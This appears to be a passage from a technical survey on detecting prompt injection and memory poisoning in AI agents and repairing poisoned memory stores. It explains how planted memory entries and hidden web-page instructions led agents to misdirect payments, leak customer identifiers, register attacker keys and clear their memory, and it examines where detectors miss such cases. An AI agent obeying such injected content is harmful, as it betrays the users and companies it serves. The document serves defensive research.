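The post-execution detector analyzes a finished run, including the tool calls, their results and the final answer. It can help an investigator or stop the next job, but it can't prevent the action it flags. Neither detector runs at step 3, after the agent has proposed a call but before the program executes it. An operator could use the same profile there, but Copty and colleagues didn't test this.

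They did test two other uses of the profile before execution. The first rewrites or blocks incoming text that conflicts with the profile. In simulated responses, it raised the average rate of correct outcomes from 69% to 85%, compared with 78% for DataFilter, a filter that works from the agent's original instructions. However, the success rate on benign requests fell from 97% to 91%. The second adds the profile to the agent's instructions. It did only slightly better (83%) than two existing ways of hardening a prompt (81% and 80%).

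### Activations, judges and repeated steps

Other detectors differ mainly in the evidence they use. An early one, TaskTracker, looks inside the model. Copty and colleagues describe it as defining task drift as a departure from the task after the model consumes untrusted data. The evidence is the change in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. If $h_{\text{before}}$ and $h_{\text{after}}$ are the activations before and after the untrusted text, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the differences,

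$$s = w \cdot (h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}}) + b$$

and a high $s$ indicates drift. Researchers learn the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from examples, and the probes generalised to attacks that were not among those examples.

TaskTracker probes the model's activations, so it can raise an alarm before the model has proposed anything. But most operators rent their model and can't see its activations, so only the provider could run the probe. Operators also want records retrieved from shared memory to change what the model does, unlike text from a hostile web page, so a probe for memory would have to separate harmful changes from useful ones.

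AlignmentCheck, part of the open-source LlamaFirewall protections for agents, does not need activations. It uses a language model to audit the agent's reasoning and actions for signs of a hijacked goal. Task Shield works similarly but checks whether each instruction and tool call contributes to the user's goals. Both use the current request as their reference, so neither would flag the question about colleagues' hotels.

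Copty and colleagues compared AlignmentCheck with their own post-execution detector on AgentDojo, where GPT-4o ran four kinds of agent without any defence. Of 10,536 usable runs, 97 contained no attack and the rest contained one of 11 types of automated prompt injection. The injected task succeeded completely in 2,480 runs. AgentDojo determined success by inspecting the simulated accounts and mailboxes, rather than using a model to judge it. All the detectors also used GPT-4o, and Copty and colleagues modified AlignmentCheck to return a score between 0 and 1 instead of yes or no. In the table, AUROC is the probability that a run with a successful attack gets a higher score than a run without one. The other two columns use a threshold of 0.5.

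| What the detector had besides the run and the request | Alarms that were right | Successful attacks caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.3% | 70.1% | 84.3% |
| The agent's configuration | 68.4% | 91.4% | 89.7% |
| The Intent Profile | 75.9% | 93.3% | 94.9% |
| AlignmentCheck, with the request as the goal | 95.9% | 91.2% | 90.9% |

Copty and colleagues treat AUROC as the main result, and the profile scores higher on it than AlignmentCheck. At the 0.5 threshold, however, AlignmentCheck looks much better. Its figures imply false alarms in about 1.2% of the runs without a successful attack, compared with about 9.1% for the profile. The two detectors' scores aren't on the same scale, so 0.5 may be a poor threshold for the profile.

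AlignmentCheck catches 91.2% of attacks with few false alarms, but its AUROC is only 90.9%. Together, these figures imply that it scored most of the attacks it missed as safer than nearly all the harmless runs, so lowering the threshold would recover few of them. AgentDojo suits AlignmentCheck because the benchmark's users are always honest and a successful attack always departs from their request. None of these attacks came from a persistent memory.

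MELON repeats the step with the user's request masked and flags an attack if the agent makes the same tool calls anyway. If the expenses agent still proposes a transfer to the same account when it can't see any claim, something else in the context must be causing the transfer. This gives some evidence about cause, which a judge reading a single run can't get. However, MELON needs a second model run, and there is little to compare when an agent works from a schedule, because there is no user request to mask.

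### How much one memory changed the outcome

MELON can show that something in the context is driving the agent, but not which record. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of each retrieved memory separately. In its opening example, an airline-booking agent retrieves five memories, including one that looks suspicious but is harmless and one that looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address. The agent uses that address, leaks the user's credentials and reports a successful booking. Changing the suspicious memory has no effect, but changing the routine one prevents the leak.

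DriftGuard learns to predict such differences from replayed jobs. For each action in a recorded job, Pan and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They restore the state just before the action and let the agent finish the job with all its retrieved memories.
2. They return to the same state, have GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite one memory to remove suspected harmful content while keeping the rest, and let the agent finish again.
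3. They compare the two runs and record four yes-or-no results for that memory.
4. They repeat the pair of runs three times and take the majority result for each of the four.

The results form what Pan and colleagues call a memory drift score:

$$\text{MDS} = (y_{\text{act}},\ y_{\text{att}},\ y_{\text{vio}},\ y_{\text{task}})$$

Here $y_{\text{act}}$ is 1 if the rewrite changes the next action (the tool, its arguments or the order of calls). The other three describe how the job ends. $y_{\text{att}}$ is 1 if an attack that succeeded with the original memory fails with the rewritten one, $y_{\text{vio}}$ is 1 if the rewrite removes a policy violation, and $y_{\text{task}}$ is 1 if the agent completes a task it had failed with the original memory. If a rewrite makes the outcome worse, these three stay at 0, because a worse outcome isn't evidence that the original memory did harm.

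An agent that retrieves four memories needs 12 replays with a rewritten memory for a single action, which is far too slow for a live service. Pan and colleagues therefore use the replays only to train a smaller model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, to estimate the four probabilities directly. It reads the request, the history of the job, the other memories, the memory in question, and a statement of the requested operation with its target, scope and time limits. The largest of the four estimates is the memory's risk:

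$$\hat{s} = \max(\hat{y}_{\text{act}},\ \hat{y}_{\text{att}},\ \hat{y}_{\text{vio}},\ \hat{y}_{\text{task}})$$

If $\hat{s}$ reaches a threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the memory before the agent reads it. DriftGuard thus works one step earlier than the check on a proposed call, and it repairs the context instead of inspecting the call and blocking the action.

#### Finding the harmful memory

The table shows how well the risk model found harmful memories when the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. MPBench is the benchmark by Dash and colleagues. AUPRC summarises the share of alarms that are right across all thresholds. A random ranking's AUPRC equals the share of harmful memories in the test. The best alternative was Claude Opus 5, which ranked the memories after reading a few examples. The last column is calculated from the prevalence and detection columns.

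| Attack data | Memories that caused drift | AUPRC, Claude Opus 5 | AUPRC, DriftGuard | Caught at 10% false alarms | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 66.8% | About 31% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 0.48 | 0.61 | 72.6% | About 46% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 0.13 | 0.24 | 55.2% | About 19% |

DriftGuard beat every prompted model on all three data sets and with all three agent models. But on MPBench, about four in five of the memories it flagged at that setting would be harmless. The gap between methods is also somewhat uncertain, because DriftGuard's AUPRC on MPBench is 0.2415 in one experiment and 0.2212 in another that appears to use the same set-up.

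Removing the job's history lowered AUPRC on AgentPoison from 0.61 to 0.47, and scrambling its order lowered AUPRC to 0.39. How dangerous a memory is evidently depends on what the agent is doing when it retrieves it, not just on the memory's text. This agrees with the earlier finding that filters miss records that look harmless by themselves.

#### Defending a running agent

Pan and colleagues then ran DriftGuard as a live defence on three other benchmarks. They tested it against explicit hijacking instructions ("direct override"), the false success records of MemoryGraft, and the dormant memories of Pulipaka and colleagues. They compared it with an adapted version of A-MemGuard and an auditor in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored each memory itself. The first four columns of figures show how often attacks succeeded, and the last two show how often the agent completed its task.

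| Attack and benchmark | No defence | Auditor | A-MemGuard | DriftGuard | Tasks done, no defence | Tasks done, DriftGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override, Mem2ActBench | 46.7% | 18.3% | 10.1% | 5.3% | 47.7% | 77.3% |
| Direct override, STATE-Bench | 21.5% | 9.8% | 7.2% | 5.3% | 49.0% | 55.7% |
| Direct override, DBBench | 26.1% | 10.3% | 9.1% | 6.0% | 52.3% | 61.8% |
| MemoryGraft, Mem2ActBench | 48.3% | 20.2% | 13.7% | 4.2% | 38.3% | 75.1% |
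| MemoryGraft, STATE-Bench | 22.6% | 10.5% | 8.2% | 6.0% | 48.4% | 53.1% |
| MemoryGraft, DBBench | 19.7% | 8.6% | 7.0% | 4.8% | 59.5% | 64.3% |
| Dormant memory, Mem2ActBench | 77.4% | 13.9% | 11.7% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 56.1% |
| Dormant memory, STATE-Bench | 23.4% | 11.0% | 9.5% | 6.2% | 45.7% | 54.0% |
| Dormant memory, DBBench | 35.8% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 5.5% | 42.5% | 60.3% |

The comparison with the auditor is the most informative because it and DriftGuard rewrite flagged memories in the same way, so DriftGuard's lower rates must come from its choice of which memories to rewrite. DriftGuard was also faster, adding 1.52 seconds per task, mostly for rewriting, compared with 6.19 for A-MemGuard and 8.53 for the auditor.

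These results are much better than one would expect from the modest precision in the detection tests. One reason is that a false alarm does less harm here, because DriftGuard rewrites a flagged memory instead of discarding it, and a good rewrite keeps the useful parts. The thresholds were therefore very low, between 0.033 and 0.093, so an estimated risk of less than one in ten was enough to trigger a rewrite. But task success collapsed when the researchers lowered the threshold until the system rewrote nearly every memory.

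The method also depends on its rewriter's judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol produces both the training comparisons and the live repairs, and Pan and colleagues keep a training pair only if the rewrite removed the suspected problem and left the rest intact. If GPT-5.6 Sol treated a false statement as an ordinary fact, the statement would stay in the rewritten memory. Both runs would then turn out the same, and the pair would give no evidence that the memory was harmful.

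Pan and colleagues acknowledge that changing one memory at a time doesn't capture the combined effect of several memories, and that a rewritten memory may still be unsafe in a new setting or under a new attack. They chose each threshold using held-out data from the same benchmark, so the operator of a new service would need comparable data, including examples of poisoned jobs. The tests didn't involve several tenants whose records use the same words with different meanings.

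### False alarms when drift is rare

In DriftGuard's detection tests, between 2.7% and 10.6% of retrieved memories caused drift. Attacks succeeded in almost a quarter of the AgentDojo runs. Drifted actions should be far rarer in an ordinary service, so a detector with the same error rates would have a larger share of false alarms there.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 have drifted. A detector catches 95% of drifted actions and wrongly flags 2% of the others. On average, it catches 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 drifted actions and flags 9,990 × 0.02 = 199.8 actions that had not drifted. The operator gets about 209 alarms, of which 9 or 10 are correct.

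In general, if $\pi$ is the share of actions that have drifted, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

which is 4.5% in this example. Raising $d$ to 100% would barely change it. For half the alarms to be real, $f$ would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

The same calculation changes the comparison on AgentDojo. If each detector kept its rates at the 0.5 threshold, both would catch about 9 of the 10 drifted actions, but AlignmentCheck would raise about 120 false alarms and the profile-based detector about 910. The false-alarm counts may be too high, since nearly all the runs without a successful attack contained a failed one, and normal work should look less suspicious. The experiment had only 97 attack-free runs, so it gives little idea of how much lower the counts would be in normal work.

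Whether 200 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after each alarm. Blocking 200 legitimate payments would make the agent a nuisance. Asking for confirmation once in every 50 actions may be tolerable if people still read each request before answering.

An operator can also check only the actions that could do serious harm. If 1,000 of the 10,000 actions are payments or deletions and all 10 drifted ones are among them, the same detector raises about 29 alarms, and about a third are real. Alternatively, a second check with the same error rates and independent mistakes would reduce the alarms from all 10,000 actions to about 13, 9 of them real. The benefit would be smaller if both checks used the same model and read the same text, because they would often make the same mistake. A fixed rule that compares the account number with payroll is a better second check, because it fails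 for different reasons than a model does.

### Slow drift

A single action may not contain enough evidence of drift. If the expenses agent gradually came to prefer low spending, a judge that examined its refusals one by one could approve them all.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tests detectors on attacks that unfold over many sessions. In one example, a secret enters a system as a configuration value, a later session summarises it as neutral prose in a weekly digest, and another session sends it out as an attachment to a status update. Nothing marks the attachment as coming from a protected source, and each session looks like office work.

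The CSTM-Bench benchmark covers 26 kinds of attack. Every scenario has a fixed reference, which is one of seven short statements of what an agent may and may not do. For example, a customer support agent may answer questions about orders but may not reveal internal systems. In one set of 54 scenarios, the evidence is spread thinly among other messages. In the other set, a model has reworded the messages to make them look milder, and 12 of the scenarios contain attacks that nobody could recognise from any single session.

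One detector judged each session separately, and another read the whole log of incoming messages at once. Both lost roughly half their ability to catch attacks when they moved from the first set to the second. This was expected for the session-by-session detector, which never saw the sessions together. The other had all the evidence, and the log fitted easily into the model's context window, so the problem was finding a few relevant messages among many harmless ones. Reading the whole log also adds a risk that messages that are harmless separately can combine into an instruction to the detector.

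A third detector kept only the 50 message fragments it ranked most significant across all sessions and passed them to the same model. It was the only one that maintained its detection rate on the second set, and it did best on both sets. Azarafrooz, who works for Intrinsec AI, designed this detector himself and tested only Claude models with first-draft prompts. He presents the results as evidence about the general design, not as precise rates.

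He also gives an information-theoretic argument for watching incoming messages instead of the system's logs. If an attacker's objective $G$ shapes a prompt $X$, which shapes what the agent and its tools do, $E$, which in turn shapes the log $L$, then each stage can only lose information about the objective:

$$I(G;X) \ge I(G;E) \ge I(G;L)$$

The inequality is correct for such a chain, but it doesn't fit most memory poisoning, where the later user's prompt is honest. A detector for poisoned memory has to read the agent's retrieved content and proposed actions as well as the prompt.

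A computer scientist at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary studied 2,614 simulated attack trajectories on agents with memory. The attacks were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Evaluations of individual steps could miss slow drift and backdoor triggers until their effects appeared in later interactions, which supports the case for following an agent over time. The Regina researcher describes the study in an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation.

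In some attacks, the agent's behaviour looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next, before the attack developed. An operator who closes a case as soon as the agent seems normal again could stop watching too early. The article shows that step-by-step checks can miss these attacks, but it gives no detection rates, so how often this happens is unknown.

Simple counts can reveal drift that no single action shows. Suppose the expenses agent handles 200 similar claims a week and normally refuses 5% of them, or about 10. If it begins to refuse 10%, or about 20, the rise suggests drift even if every refusal came with a good excuse, because chance alone would produce a total that high in less than 1% of normal weeks. The operator should take the normal rate from a period when the agent was known to be working properly, because a rate continually updated from recent weeks would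 drift along with the agent.

### False beliefs

A check on goals works best against replaced goals and changed rules, two of the three effects of poisoned context described earlier. If a stored note raises the approval limit to €5,000, the reference statement still gives the limit as €500, so the judge can detect that a payment of €2,300 needs a manager's approval. The check is less effective against the third effect, a false belief, because the goal and the rules stay the same.

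When the attacker's note gives a wrong account for the Lyon office, the agent still intends to pay the employee the €430 she claimed, and its reasoning still describes a refund. AlignmentCheck would find that the agent is pursuing the user's request, and Task Shield would find that the transfer appears to contribute to it. The Intent Profile also allows refunds. MELON would probably find no transfer after masking the claim, because the claim prompts the payment and the note only changes where the money goes. DriftGuard might catch the note, as it caught the payment address in the airline example, but only if it has learned to treat such a detail as suspicious.

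The judge needs an independent source for the fact, because the agent's intentions are sound and better reasoning about them won't solve the problem. The reference statement can provide one by specifying where each important argument must come from, for instance that the account number must match the payroll record. The check in step 3 then compares two numbers, and it catches an honest typing error as well as an attack. Copty and colleagues used profiles with constraints of this kind on AgentDojo.

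Some beliefs can't be checked against such a record. No database records what an analyst means by "last year", for example. Before the hospital's agent reuses a colleague's date filter, it can show the analyst the dates and let her correct them.

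## Tracing harm to a memory entry and repairing the store

Checks before an action will miss some poisoned records, and someone then has to trace the harm back to its source. Suppose a company's agents start putting customers' identification numbers into reports for the board, which its privacy rules forbid. Because the model wrote the numbers, the company retrains it and tests the new version on prompts without any stored memories. The new version passes, but when it returns to service it retrieves the same poisoned entry, because retraining changed $f$ but not $S$.

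### A planted policy

Ahad and colleagues call this mistake the Misattribution Gap. They built a reporting system in which one agent looked up the company's rules, another summarised them and a third wrote the report. All three read from a shared store that began with 90 genuine documents, and the system saved their outputs there after each session. An attacker with permission to upload files added one document, worded like an official policy, that led agents to include a forbidden identifier such as a customer or patient number.

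The researchers prepared 70 of these documents but set aside five because the main model, gpt-oss-20b, included the identifier even without them. The other 65 raised the share of outputs with the identifier by an average of 69 percentage points. In 59 cases, the model's written reasoning cited the document as its authority. In the other six, the model complied without mentioning the document.

Most of this measured harm depends on a language model's judgement. A text search found the forbidden field in 19.5% of outputs, and adding a judge model raised the figure to 87.7%. Ahad and colleagues explain that many outputs conveyed the identifier without using its name.

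They then followed 14 of the most effective documents, with four models, over 20 simulated sessions. By session 5, the share of outputs without the identifier had fallen to 19.3% of its starting value, and it was no higher at session 20. With a clean store, the share rose slightly. The researchers measured only at sessions 0, 5, 10 and 20, and in 57% of the document-model pairs the agents adopted the planted rule at once, even though the paper's name for the attack, Semantic Norm Drift, suggests a gradual slide.

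Ahad and colleagues tested whether an existing tool would identify the cause by giving 64 harmful cases to Who&When, which offers three attribution methods. Its binary-search method returned "model misalignment" in all 64. The method that reads the whole log at once split evenly between memory and model, and the step-by-step method gave an ambiguous verdict every time. The paper's abstract mentions only the 64 wrong binary-search verdicts. Who&When is also designed to find which agent caused a failure and when, not to choose between memory and model.

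Ahad and colleagues did not retrain any model, so the cycle of retraining and relapse they argue for is untested. Retraining might help if it taught the model never to print customer numbers, whatever the policy. But the document would still be in the store, where it could mislead another model. They also claim that field data show 31 organisations caught in this cycle. Those are the 31 companies that Microsoft found planting instructions in other people's assistants, not victims that had retrained a model.

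### What access to the memory adds

Ahad and colleagues also claim to prove that, for any sequence of session logs from an agent with a poisoned memory, a misaligned agent with a clean memory could produce an identical sequence. A misaligned agent here is one whose training left it inclined to break the rule. They conclude that no audit of the model can distinguish the two, whether by red-teaming (trying to provoke the bad behaviour) or by analysing activations.

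The claim that a log can't distinguish a poisoned agent from one trained to behave the same way holds if the log contains only requests, outputs and filter verdicts, because one can always imagine a model trained to give the same outputs equally often. But the proof defines the log as also containing the text each agent retrieved, so only the poisoned agent's log includes the planted policy. The proof replaces the policy with harmless filler and asserts that no field in the log distinguishes the two. The filter verdicts may be the same for both, but the retrieved text is different. An investigator can read it and ask the compliance department whether it issued that policy.

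The conclusion about red-teaming doesn't follow either. A red team can run the same request with and without the stored memories and compare

$$f(u, x, R(S, u, x)) \quad \text{with} \quad f(u, x, \varnothing)$$

With an empty memory view, a model will keep printing customer numbers only if the tendency comes from the model itself. Ahad and colleagues made nearly the same comparison when they measured each document's effect against runs without that document.

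An investigator with access to the store can also check who wrote an entry and when, and an origin label such as MP-IFC's makes this quicker. Assigning blame still requires judgement. For example, a badly trained model might print customer numbers whenever it reads any reporting policy. Removing a genuine, sound policy would then stop the harm, even though the model is at fault.

### Removing an entry and rerunning the task

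Comparing a full store with an empty one shows whether memory matters, but not which entry does. Ahad and colleagues test entries one at a time. With a copy of the store from the time of the harm, an investigator would proceed as follows:

1. Rerun the harmful task three times. If the harm doesn't recur in at least two runs, stop, because there is nothing stable to explain.
2. Rank the entries by how often the agents retrieved them.
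3. Remove the top entry from the copy and rerun the task three times.
4. If at least two runs are now harmless, report that entry as the cause. Otherwise put it back, remove the next one and repeat.

The researchers tested the method on 25 attacks, which reused eight planted documents, and on 14 benign scenarios. In one attack the harm did not recur. The method found the planted document in 21 of the other 24 attacks (87.5%) and raised no false alarms in the benign scenarios.

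Zero false alarms in 14 scenarios is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 19%. The benign scenarios may also have been too easy. The method stops at step 1 if there is no harm, so a harder test would use harm that came from the model itself. The published figures are from the sixth version of the experiment, the first to meet all the researchers' targets. That version detected 84% of all 25 attacks. Earlier versions detected between 76% and 84%, and two of those versions raised a false alarm.

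In the three missed cases, gpt-oss-20b kept printing patient identifiers after the planted document was gone. Ahad and colleagues attribute this, like MP-IFC's failures on health records, to the model inferring identifiers from earlier outputs. If those outputs came from poisoned sessions, the store was still contaminated.

#### Cost and chance

Testing all 91 documents could take 276 runs of the three-agent system (3 + 91 × 3). An investigator who has a log of what the agents retrieved would need only 30, because each agent retrieved three documents, so at most nine could have mattered directly. The reruns also need simulated tools so that they don't send a suspicious payment again.

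An investigator can blame the wrong memory entry because the agent's behavior varies between runs. Suppose the harm occurs in 70% of runs, and the investigator removes one entry at a time, reruns the task three times, and blames the entry if fewer than two runs are harmful. Removing an unrelated entry will then seem to fix the problem 22% of the time. If the investigator tests five unrelated entries before reaching the real cause, there is about a 70% chance of stopping too early. If the harm occurs in 95% of runs, that chance is only about 4%. Rerunning the task more times for each entry reduces the risk but takes more computation.

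#### Several entries together

The method finds no cause when two entries contain the same false account number, because the harm remains after either one is removed. If the harm needs two entries together, removing either one stops it, so the method reports one and leaves the other. Pan and colleagues, whose DriftGuard estimates a memory's effect before the agent acts, cite an attack, MemCollusion, that builds harmful combinations from fragments that look harmless separately.

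Nine entries form 36 pairs and 511 possible groups, so testing every group soon becomes impractical. *MemAudit* (2026) aims to find a set of entries whose removal reduces harm, using several harmful events and a way to replay the agent. An investigator could also remove all nine entries and, if the harm stops, restore them in groups to see when it returns. This works even when two entries duplicate each other.

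### Reconstructing an attack from logs

Sometimes nobody can rerun the task, because the model has changed or the web page has gone. Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTracer*, work from the agent's existing logs instead. In their example, a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to GitHub. The release page contains a hidden instruction, so the agent also registers an attacker's access key and later clears its working memory. If an investigator notices only the cleared memory, the tracing goes like this:

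1. AgentTracer finds the call that cleared the memory and the user request that preceded it.
2. It uses the agent's written reasoning to link each tool call to the request, page or file that prompted it.
3. It compares each call with what the user authorised, looking at the action, its target and any conditions.
4. It follows the unauthorised calls backwards until it reaches content from outside, in this case the release page.

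The reconstructed chain includes the attacker's key, so the company knows to revoke it. A counterfactual test on the cleared memory might identify the page but wouldn't reveal what else the agent did because of the page.

Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on logs of successful attacks mixed with 1,800 normal requests and 9,000 normal tool calls. In 94.17% of the 600 attacks, it found the exact log line where the hostile text entered. On average, 93.56% of the calls in the chains it reconstructed belonged to the attack. These results aren't comparable with the 87.5% for counterfactual testing, which came from different attacks and a different task.

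These attacks ran within one session. When the harm comes from a poisoned memory, an investigator has to trace it to the stored entry and then through the session that wrote that entry. Yao and colleagues tested 45 such cases and found where the attack entered in more than 85% of them, but they call the experiment exploratory and exclude it from their main results.

AgentTracer depends on the agent's reasoning records. Its accuracy fell from 91% to 74% when the researchers instead linked calls by their order in time. Written reasoning can also omit the real cause, as it did in six of the 65 planted-policy cases. AgentTracer traces tool calls, so it doesn't cover planted-policy cases in which the agent only prints a forbidden number. It could also miss a false belief. If a user tells the agent to take a payee from a file, AgentTracer treats that payee as authorised, even if the file is wrong.

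Yao and colleagues object that counterfactual tests produce false positives, since removing a legitimate file can also prevent the harmful action. The two methods could be combined, using the logs to narrow down the candidates and the reruns to confirm which ones affected the action.

### Why deleting the original fails

Finding the original entry is only the start of the repair. Suppose an investigator has traced a misdirected hotel refund to entry A in the expenses agent's memory. The store also holds four other entries:

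| Entry | Content | Made from | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Note: pay Lyon claims into account X | A web page | Withdraw, keep as evidence |
| B | Record of a successful €430 refund to account X | A | Withdraw, keep for recovering the money |
| C | Summary: Lyon refunds go to X, and hotel claims need an itemised receipt | B and D | Rebuild from D alone |
| D | Rule: hotel claims need an itemised receipt | The finance manager | Keep |
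| E | Skill: for a Lyon claim, reuse the account from the latest Lyon refund | B | Withdraw, replace with a payroll lookup |

If the operator deletes only A, the agent can still retrieve B, C or E for the next Lyon claim, and the write-back loop continues. MemoryDojo (Yang et al.) calls this propagation, to distinguish it from the persistence of the original entry.

Deleting every entry that mentions X isn't enough either. Entry E contains no account number, but the agent follows it to the company's payment history, finds that the latest Lyon refund went to X, and pays X again. The operator has to trace how the entries were created instead of relying on their contents.

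Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, define the affected set accordingly. If $F$ is the set of bad sources and $E^{\text{inf}}$ the set of links from each entry to the entries made from it, the repair must cover

$$C(F) = \text{Reach}(F; E^{\text{inf}})$$

which is everything one can reach from $F$ by following the links. Here $F$ is {A} and $C(F)$ is {A, B, C, E}.

Few systems keep complete links between memory entries and the entries derived from them. Ding and colleagues point out that one fact can survive in logs, summaries, embeddings, cached prompts and skills, and that a lossy summary may already have destroyed the links needed for a repair. If a derived entry doesn't record its source, the operator has to find that entry some other way.

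### Quarantine, rebuilding and snapshots

The operator should first quarantine suspect entries so that agents can't retrieve them but the investigator can. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends quarantining entries and recording their origins before deleting anything, because deletion can destroy evidence. AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* recommends an append-only history, which lets an investigator replay past states, and describes a signal that quarantines affected entries across all downstream agents.

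The operator can then rebuild what was useful. MEMOREPAIR withdraws the whole affected set and returns an entry to service only after it has passed a check. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the system rebuilds entry $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $w_i$ the value of the rebuilt entry, $c_i$ the cost of rebuilding it, and $\lambda$ the weight given to cost. The system chooses the entries that maximise

$$\sum_i w_i x_i - \lambda \sum_i c_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i \le x_j \ \text{ whenever } i \text{ needs } j$$

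The constraint prevents an entry from returning before the entries it relies on. A standard graph algorithm solves the problem exactly.

Restoring a snapshot of the whole store needs no links. If A entered on 3 March, the snapshot from 2 March contains none of the affected entries. But if the company discovers the fraud on 21 April, restoring it also removes seven weeks of legitimate entries, perhaps including the finance manager's rule. The company can add these back from a versioned history, but if it includes B, the summariser may write C again. Restoring a snapshot also fails if the investigator has the date wrong and the snapshot already contains A.

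Afterwards, the operator should rerun the original task and several related ones, then repeat the tests in a later session. Lin and colleagues describe After-DeleteBench, a benchmark that checks whether an agent can reconstruct deleted information, store it again and recall it later, and compares the results with those of agents that never had the information. In the example, such a test would reveal a copy of E that the operator had missed.

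### How well repair works

Researchers have measured recovery much less often than attacks. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared 12 earlier evaluations and found that none fully tested whether a repair removes the poison and also keeps the harmless memories users need. They ran their own benchmark's 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. After each successful poisoning, they asked the agent in general terms to clean its memory, without naming the bad entry.

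The agents removed the harmful content in 86.3% of cases but kept all the required harmless memories in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%. The table shows how often they did both with GPT-5.5.

| Memory system | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in files | 87.5% | 51.2% |
| Mem0 | 86.0% | 62.0% |
| Mem0-Graph | 86.7% | 35.0% |
| A-MEM | 93.3% | 24.0% |

A-MEM has the best result with one agent and the worst with the other, so an operator can't predict recovery from the memory system alone. Chen and colleagues ran each case only once per combination. The repair began right after the poisoning, before the agents had used the entry in later work, so these figures don't cover entries like B, C and E.

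Zhao and colleagues tested derived entries after ordinary deletions, corrections and tool changes rather than attacks. Six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries available to agents. MEMOREPAIR left none, but its design ensures this when it has complete links, which the experiment supplied. It was less successful at recovering useful content. After deletions, it restored only 22.4% of the repairable entries on one benchmark and 5.1% on the other.

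A small benchmark called PurgeBench, which *memorywire* describes, does use hostile content. It plants 30 poisoned entries and scores a repair by

$$RC = \text{HM}(ER, UR) \times RR$$

where $ER$ is the share of poison removed, $UR$ the share of useful content kept, $RR$ the resistance to the poison's return, and HM the harmonic mean, which is low if either of its inputs is low. Doing nothing and wiping the store both score zero. Of seven procedures, deleting everything from untrusted sources did best, at 0.64. Content detectors scored 0.036. No automatic procedure could remove a hostile instruction from inside an otherwise true and trusted memory without destroying the memory too, so such entries need a human reviewer. The same person wrote *memorywire* and PurgeBench, and nobody else has audited the benchmark.

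Some automatic repair methods also assume that poison is rare. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes one that assumes only a small fraction of records are malicious. This may be true on the day of the attack but not after agents have spent weeks storing work affected by the poison.

### Actions already taken

Repairing the store doesn't recover the €430. The investigator also needs to list every session that retrieved A, B, C or E, including those where the user noticed nothing, and what the agent did in each. Some of this work can't wait until the repair is finished, because a bank may be able to stop a recent transfer but not one from March. The company may also have to revoke access keys, correct reports and warn people who received files from the agent, since their own assistants may have stored the false account.

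Records outside the memory store need correcting too. Until the finance team marks the refund to account X as fraudulent, an agent with a clean store can look up the last Lyon payment and learn the wrong account again.
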